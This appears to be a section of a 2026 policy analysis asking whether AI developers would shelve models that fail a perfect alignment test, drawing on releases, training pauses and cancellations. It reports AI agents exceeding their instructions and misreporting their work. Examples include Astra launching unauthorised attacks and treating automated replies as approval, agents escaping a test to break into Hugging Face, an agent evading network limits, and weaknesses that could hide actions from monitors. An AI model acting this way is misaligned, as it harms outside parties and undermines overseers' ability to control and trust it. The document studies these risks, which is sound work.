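Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests of behaviour and Apollo's research task, but worse in AISI's simulation. AISI gave the models difficult security challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI's system card reports 60 cases in 499 runs of Astra attacking simulated software projects unrelated to its task, and 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. AISI's own report put the rate of completed attacks at 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's report, which included the comparison with Sol, appeared on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release.

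The attacks are hard to interpret. Astra often asked for permission first, which the earlier models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. It also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test.

The same problem weakens the good alignment results. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days, and it did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. METR had warned in June about this situation, in which a model shows far fewer visible faults but might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI could therefore be fairly sure that Astra was harder to monitor, but much less sure that it was aligned. It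 still cited the alignment results as the reason it was "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of limited use before employees could use it widely. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the public release then began with selected customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors for misalignment whenever customers have Astra use tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI thus accepted a noticeable alignment tax to release a model it had doubts about. But monitoring is a weaker safeguard for a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors work much better when they can see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but actions alone may not distinguish deliberate sabotage from an honest mistake.

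Artificial Analysis ranked Astra level with Anthropic's best model at the time. If OpenAI had held Astra back, it would have had to compete using Sol, and its customers would have kept using Sol, which behaved worse in most of the tests. A perfect test might fail both models. If a company then withheld only new failing models, it would leave the older and possibly worse one in use, so it would also need to test the models already on the market.

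Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release also made several safety experts fear that other developers would copy its design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, in which information passes through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Kokotajlo, the forecaster, told OpenAI's chief scientist that others might take the design further even if OpenAI did not. OpenAI was fairly confident that the new design had not caused Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Even so, if one developer releases a model that is harder to monitor, others could find it easier to justify doing the same.

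OpenAI did not withdraw Astra after AISI's report. It shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In early December, AISI reported that Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol had always failed. AISI had asked for the attack and turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The result therefore shows what the models can do rather than what they are inclined to do, but it means an unauthorised attack by one of them could do much more damage than one by Sol. OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

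### Whether customers mind

Companies have released models with faults they had measured, and the cases of o3 and Sol could suggest that companies will deploy misaligned models and that customers will complain but use them anyway. But companies don't accept every fault. Anthropic repaired the early version of Opus 4 before releasing the model, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days.

Evidence about customers is thinner and mostly anecdotal. The users in the GPT-4o trial liked the flattering version, and OpenAI thinks that training on users' ratings may have helped to make it flattering. So customers can reward a fault before they recognise it as one. After the launch, a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the flattery was manipulation. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's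 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so such an obvious fault could quickly embarrass the company, which could also correct it at almost no cost.

Customers had to choose between honesty and ability when deciding whether to use o3. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says that o3 seemed smarter than any other model he had used, but that it tried to put fabricated information into his email drafts. Another user compared working with o3 to delegating, and treated checking for invented facts as a new skill to learn. Both are enthusiasts who follow new models closely, so they may put up with more than a bank or hospital would. But their reactions suggest that people will tolerate dishonesty in a useful product if they think they can catch it.

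OpenAI's total sales would not show whether METR's findings about Sol deterred any customers. The company was also improving its products and finding new customers, and some buyers would never have heard of METR. Customers who did object may have had no better-aligned model to switch to, as AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. A clearer test of demand for alignment would be whether customers choose a model known to be better aligned over a similar one that costs less or does more.

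Customers would probably react more strongly to a model that might steal from them than to one that invents a fact in an email, because their own money would be at risk. But the harm could fall on someone else. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside software developers to help with the task the user had set. A customer in that user's position might get what they wanted and never learn how the model had done it.

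## Releases and training runs that were held back

The same companies also held models back in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release. Anthropic kept its most capable model from most customers for about four months and later postponed training its next one. These decisions are better evidence about a perfect test than the releases, because proof of misalignment would have given the companies even more reason to hold back. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and several had more to do with hackers and weak security than with misalignment.

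### The Hugging Face incident

Several of the delays followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their own models had also broken into other organisations during tests.

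After the incident, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could seize computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

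A perfect test of the model could have shown OpenAI that the agents were misaligned, but it would not have found the security gaps they also needed to get out.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. On 18 August, it described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It said it did this because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical.

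During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs to check its safeguards and prioritized moving safety research to more secure systems. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra six days after restarting that run. OpenAI says that the stricter security was very costly and delayed its research, and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

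The second pause began after an agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run got past network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff who received its most serious kind of alert should stop the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, staff took longer to stop the run than the rules allowed.

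OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days fit the other dates if OpenAI counted from the day of the incident. It didn't disclose the incident until 25 September, so the public knew about the pause only for its last six days.

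Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI closed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

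In September, OpenAI mainly repaired the systems around its models. That was a sensible response to an escape, and it gave the company a clear way to end the pause. A failed alignment test would be harder to deal with, because closing a gap in the network would leave the model just as misaligned. A company eager to resume might settle for better containment instead of a model that passes.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

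On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. This is the closest real case to a developer shelving a failing model. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

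The model OpenAI held back was a better product in other respects. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping short when a task becomes difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. That persistence may make an agent more useful but also more likely to exceed its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

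OpenAI, a commercial company, refused to sell a more capable model because of its alignment. It did so on much weaker evidence than a perfect test would provide, and when it was not clearly in the lead. Artificial Analysis had just scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 five points above GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up a chance to catch up. The case is evidence against the view that competition always forces developers to release what they have.

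However, the cancellation never left OpenAI without a leading product. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before the cancellation. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that it had also launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for an improvement than they would have for GPT-6.1.

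The model's faults would also have hurt OpenAI's own customers. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work can delete a client's files or send an email that nobody approved, and the client will blame OpenAI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared the decision to a carmaker withholding a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison fits because much of the harm would have fallen on customers. It leaves open whether OpenAI would have cancelled an equally profitable model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else.

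The timing probably mattered too. OpenAI was in its second training pause and had recently admitted that its agents had targeted US government websites. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined calls for slower AI development. Another incident would have been unusually embarrassing, so the company might have chosen differently at another time.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 but kept selling GPT-6 Astra, even though AISI's report of Astra's unauthorised attacks came out the same day. Withdrawing a product takes away existing revenue and disrupts customers who have built things with it, while cancelling a launch only postpones revenue. Companies would therefore be more reluctant to act on a perfect test if a model failed it after launch.

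OpenAI also kept most of what it had built. It planned to investigate the cause of the faults, reuse the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, and reward better behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in comments collected by the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault may leave the cause in place. A perfect test would have helped most here, because OpenAI could have used it to check whether the repair worked on GPT-6.2 before releasing it.

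### Mythos and other limited releases

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class models for a different reason. It had these models, then its most capable, in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime it gave access only to selected partners, who used the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Amodei gave this account in an October reply to critics, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

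At the current pace, four months of progress is about 5 points on Epoch's index, or nearly a third of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A rival that would have been four months behind can catch up during a delay of that length. Selling the model to everyone would almost certainly have earned more, though Amodei has an obvious interest in stressing the sacrifice.

Anthropic restricted Mythos because people could use it to attack computer systems, and it ended the restriction once it had stronger safeguards against such misuse. The danger did not depend on misalignment, since even a model verified as aligned would have needed the same precautions if it did what criminals asked. Screening users would not be enough to make a model that failed the alignment test safe to release. The case does show that Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors, was willing to give up much of its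 lead for safety.

Although Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day it was announced, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer. A company that limits a failing model to trusted partners would also risk unauthorised access.

Meta and Google provide weaker examples. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But he used the delay to suggest that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Google gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A restricted launch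 can reflect caution or a shortage of computing power, so this one is weak evidence of how Google would treat a model that failed a misalignment test.

### The training run that Anthropic postponed

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

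Anthropic therefore acted before there was a model to test. This kind of restraint is hard, because a company can tell itself that training is harmless and that it will decide about release later. It also helps prevent the unintentional deployment that worries Carlsmith, in which a model escapes during training. But a perfect test could not yet have given a result, so the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's general caution than of what it would do with a model that had failed.

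Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If those people stay in their new roles, the effect on Anthropic's capabilities research could outlast the delay.

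Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule limits internal deployment, which outsiders usually can't see. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 did not necessarily affect its internal use. The wait gives staff some time to study a model before it influences its successors. Amodei called the rule an experiment and wants a law requiring a much longer wait.

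Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, but Scripps News reported that the company had continued to update its existing Mythos and Fable lines. Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that it is holding models back while customers continue to receive better ones.

These steps went further than Anthropic had promised. In September, it committed to carrying out only one part of Amodei's plan alone, which was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Amodei left limits on the pace of progress to agreements between companies and governments. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed publicly in October, stated the same position, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Five weeks later, Amodei described a delay that did not depend on any rival. A developer may therefore do more than its stated policy promises,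 at least when the delay is short.

### What rivals released meanwhile

Both the companies that were holding back and their rivals kept releasing models during these delays. The table adds the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to release dates from Gangwar, Tech Trenches and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Restraint | Same company's releases | Rivals' releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, 20 September to 1 October | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
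| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November); four Gemini 4 models from mid-October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November); Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

The most telling case is Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5, which came ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace and two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Anthropic probably didn't know about the pause, because OpenAI had not yet announced it. The episode shows why a secret pause can't encourage anyone to reciprocate, whereas the cautious leader's visible pause does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It doesn't show a rival taking advantage of restraint it knew about.

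Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model, Neon, less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement and said it came first in a ranking of coding agents. Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its October prospectus, so Google could have known that a competitor was slowing down. We can't tell whether this affected Google's schedule, since companies plan launches long in advance.

OpenAI answered Amodei within hours with a statement of principle, but it announced no delay of its own. In the statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI should become. Tech Trenches points out that they set no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

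OpenAI had already lost time that autumn to two pauses totaling 25 days, compared with Anthropic's 42 or more, though the pauses covered different kinds of work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that OpenAI's difficulties had delayed it about as much as Anthropic was now delaying itself. If so, Anthropic could delay without losing much ground to its main rival. But the two companies did not coordinate, and OpenAI had paused in response to its own incidents. The public record to early December contains no clear case of one developer delaying a model because another had done so.

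### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that frequent model releases are central to its business. It said that new models increase customer use and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It described safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns. The company had separately disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

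Anthropic also said in its final prospectus that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. The warning confirms that the company thought restraint could hurt it commercially, but it isn't a forecast, because prospectuses list even unlikely risks.

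Recent results suggest that that price depends heavily on the quality of the latest model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz calls a slowdown by Anthropic's standards. He thinks this was partly because users disliked several of its models while GPT-6 Astra impressed them. As a rough illustration, if the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost nearly $800 million at the third-quarter rate. The loss would be greater if customers left for a rival in the meantime and did not return.

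Each week of delay may also give up more technical progress than it used to. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, stopping all progress for six weeks would now give up as much as stopping for about 8 to 18 weeks would have a year earlier. Anthropic's delay stops much less than all progress, but if AI continues to speed up its own development, a six-week delay will give up more than it does now.

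Investors did not appear alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The shares had risen only about 7% in the morning, after the news of the delay, so more than half of the gain came later.

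Anyone who had read the prospectus in October also knew about the delay already, so the share price could have reflected it from the first day of trading on 19 November. Anthropic's value had since then fallen from about $2 trillion to $1.3 trillion before this rise, so the shares may have been recovering. The rise shows at most that a six-week delay did not worry investors enough to outweigh everything else affecting the price.

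OpenAI may have given up a chance to raise money because of safety concerns. It had filed confidentially for a share listing in June, but Altman indicated that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's $81 billion sale showed how much a listing can raise. But OpenAI had just disclosed hundreds of misbehaving agents, so it might have expected a poor reception from investors anyway.

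### Whether anyone can check

Critics argue that outsiders cannot verify the delays. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

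There is some reason to believe the delay is real. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. An employee who knew the announcement was false could also expose it. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the delay, but these checks do less to stop it from describing the delay flatteringly. A company could set an ambitious internal date, miss it for ordinary reasons and truthfully say it had used the extra time to improve safety.

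The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Outsiders would need to know when training ended, which jobs used the new model and whether each job was safety or capabilities research. The two are often hard to tell apart, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it a better researcher. Anthropic has not said that anyone will keep and publish a log of these jobs. Its embedded evaluators could do so, and Amodei has suggested that they could judge what counts as safety research.

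A trusted inspector could use a perfect alignment test to confirm that a company was not selling models that failed it, but not to confirm that the company had postponed a training run.

Critics also say that companies hold back less than they claim, because customers hardly notice. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it listed its shares, and announced its delay eleven days after the listing. OpenAI cancelled one version of Astra when newly released models were available and the replacement was only weeks away. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to coincide with launches or fundraising, but concedes it can't prove anyone planned this. Some overlap is inevitable, because a large AI company launches something or raises money almost every month.

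The objection weakens the claim that holding a model back is a sacrifice more than the claim that it improves safety. If OpenAI can replace a deceptive model with a better-behaved one in a few weeks, the public gets a safer model and OpenAI loses little, as expected when the alignment tax is low. This is still weak evidence of what a developer would do if it had no replacement to offer.

### Amodei's race to the top

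Amodei replies in general terms that Anthropic can do more good by staying at the frontier and behaving responsibly there than by falling behind. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explains that this strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to spread them through market-like pressure. For example, when new employees joined because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

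He lists other costly choices. Anthropic refuses to sell its services to companies controlled from China, and its biological safeguards are strict enough that competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists. Mowshowitz accepts that several of these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations sometimes forced Anthropic to make them. He also doubts the strategy of competing for the lead in order to influence rivals. He thinks it gives them more reason to race, and that a company might influence them just as well from second place.

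Events in 2026 partly support the strategy. ANI reported in September that Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Hosting evaluators costs a company little compared with delaying a model, and it doesn't slow the company down. There is much less evidence that companies will follow a rival in holding back models. Delaying a model may make a company more attractive to job candidates, but a rival would still have to weigh that benefit against months of lost sales.

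Amodei's strategy also limits restraint, because a company that believes it must stay at the front to do any good can justify slowing down only while it expects to stay there. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's prospectus gives a stronger reason not to slow down. As Mowshowitz reads it, the prospectus claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to improve its own AI.

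A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the reasoning with numbers. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone looks like a mistake, even though going ahead carries a 20% risk of disaster. If a failed test lowered the developer's own figure to 30%, the developer should prefer the rival to go first. But the developer would probably say that the 30% applies only to the model that failed, and that its next one will be better.

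In all of the 2026 delays, the developer (OpenAI or Anthropic) was at or near the front of the field, had other models to sell, and could expect to resume within weeks or months. These cases support the prediction that a leading developer with proof that a model was misaligned would shelve it while repairing or replacing it. The record includes no developer that held back a release or training run while falling steadily behind and knowing of no method that would produce an aligned model.

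Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Even several failed tests would not meet that condition as long as someone at the company had an idea for another attempt.

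## Developers who do not run the test or ignore it

Most of the restraint in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both test their models for misalignment and publish many of the results. A perfect test would do less to restrain a developer that never ran it, kept the result secret or deployed the model anyway.

### Who reports testing for misalignment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and seven independent experts used it to grade the developers. For misalignment, the institute relied on the documents that developers publish with their main models, so it counted only tests described there. The table gives these findings and the experts' grade for each developer's risk assessment as a whole.

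| Developer and model | Misalignment tests described | Result reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Audits of behaviour, tests of covert abilities, monitoring of training | Very low risk, but higher than before Mythos | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Deception tests, simulated reruns of internal coding work, outside tests by Apollo | Slightly more misaligned than earlier models, but not severely | C+ |
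| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tests of stealth and awareness of its situation, outside tests for sabotage | Below the company's alert threshold | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Tests of misaligned tendencies, sabotage and escape | Moderate or lower risk of losing control | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | One benchmark for deception and one for sycophancy | Deception and manipulation both increased | D− |
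| DeepSeek V4, Z.ai GLM-5, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | F for each |

Five of the nine developers described some test for misalignment, but some did much more than others. xAI's two benchmarks are a limited check on a model's goals. Google's own tests mostly measured abilities that Gemini would need in order to scheme, rather than whether it schemes. Z.ai published GLM-5's score on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute did not count this as risk assessment.

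Even a developer that tests a lot can miss something serious. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in a model version that was strongly inclined to join a simulated Hugging Face attack. A perfect test would have caught the problem, but only if the developer had run it.

Narrower audits also find large differences between developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the documents that accompany open-weight models. The amount of safety discussion in them depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical features. Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Many documents warned that a model might produce harmful content but didn't name a test or describe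 a failure. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which only four had their own system cards, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Untested or unpublished

A developer that describes no tests may have run some and kept the results private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. For example, it found no misalignment tests for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, yet its experts praised Alibaba for disclosing misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers and for its response to an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Alibaba evidently knew more about misalignment than it reported in its documents for that model.

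Z.ai described no misalignment tests either, but it answered the institute's survey, and the institute credited it with some protection against threats from internal use. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not answer the survey.

Chinese developers also have to give regulators information they don't necessarily publish, including security assessments. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, so these assessments need not cover scheming.

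The institute can't verify what companies publish, and assumes that their official reports are true. An auditor with access to internal records could check the reports and look for what they leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes such audits, in which independent experts get deep but secure access to non-public information. METR has done something similar on a small scale. One of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

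Not testing and not publishing the result have different remedies. A developer that has hidden a failed test already knows about the danger, and disclosure would let customers, rivals and governments respond. Disclosure can't do this if the developer never ran the test, because there is no result to disclose.

With a perfect test, a developer that published no result would look more suspicious than it does now. At present, a company can reasonably say that alignment tests are expensive, unreliable and easy to misread. If the test were cheap and never wrong, any developer whose model passed would want to advertise the result, and customers could assume that a model with no published result had failed. The pressure to publish would be weak if customers didn't care about the result, and it wouldn't apply to a model used only internally.

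### Four ways past a test that never errs

A developer may skip the test to save time, or because it would rather not know the result. Executives who know that a model failed may have to explain their decision to employees or a court, while those who never looked can sincerely say they have no evidence of a problem. A company that doesn't look can miss a great deal. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

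A developer can also leave testing until a model's public release approaches, and by then the company may already have been using the model internally. Leading developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). OpenAI, the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use, said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. It later required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before most employees could use it.

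*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that a misaligned model helping with AI research in the meantime could distort safety results, put exploitable flaws into code or poison the data that the company uses to train later models. A perfect test at launch might show that a later model was misaligned too, but it would not reverse the damage.

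Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how internally used models score on misalignment tests, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Some laws require developers to assess the risks of internal use, but there is no standard way to report the results. Testing a model before internal use could still be too late, because the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. Developers would also need to test versions of the model during training.

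Open-weight models create a different gap, because other people can alter a model after it has passed. People can remove the guardrails from such models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Someone who retrains a model that passed may turn it into one that would fail, and never test it again. The original developer also cannot recall downloaded copies, whereas OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day because customers used it on OpenAI's computers. Companies that host models for others could refuse altered versions that have not passed the test, but people could still run them privately.

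Finally, a developer can accept the result but deny that it matters. It might say that the model performs only harmless tasks, that customers will supervise it, or that its misalignment is mild. xAI measured an increase in deception and manipulation in Grok 4.1 but set no threshold for either and still made it the company's main model. The institute also found no procedure at xAI that links breaches of its risk thresholds to deployment decisions. But benchmark scores are easier to dismiss than proof, so this case is weak evidence of what xAI would do if a model failed a perfect test. More careful companies also make such judgments. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after finding it slightly more misaligned than earlier models, because it saw no sign of severe misalignment.

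### Ten developers with failing models

If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a failing model, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each developer's chance would have to fall to about 1% to bring that below 10%. If each developer had three failing models in succession, at 5% each time, the chance of at least one deployment would be about 79%.

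Ten developers could plausibly be in a position to deploy a failing model. Twenty companies had promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from AI, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Not all of these companies build frontier models, but developers outside the group could also deploy a failing model.

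The calculation assumes that all developers are equally careful, which the audits make doubtful. If nine would never deploy a failing model and the tenth had a 50% chance of doing so, the average would still be 5%, but the chance of at least one deployment would be 50%. Persuading the nine careful developers to be more careful would not reduce that chance.

The formula also assumes that developers don't influence each other. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers the same formula for a group of AI systems, any of which might cause a disaster, and rejects it partly because developers would react to failed attempts. Similarly, if one company's failing model did visible but limited damage, other companies might decide not to deploy theirs. But companies might also copy a reckless rival, as people tended to do in the race experiment. Copying doesn't change the chance that somebody deploys first, but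 it increases the number who follow.

### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer that goes ahead need not be selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone but have to estimate whether an action would do more good than harm. If any of them can act alone, the person with the most favourable estimate decides for the whole group. This leads to the unilateralist's curse, in which the action happens too often even if the group's average estimate is accurate.

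One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but almost no rabbits lived wild there before then. They soon became one of the country's most hated pests.

In the mathematical version, an action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so people are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If V is −1, each person has a 16% chance of estimating it as positive. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

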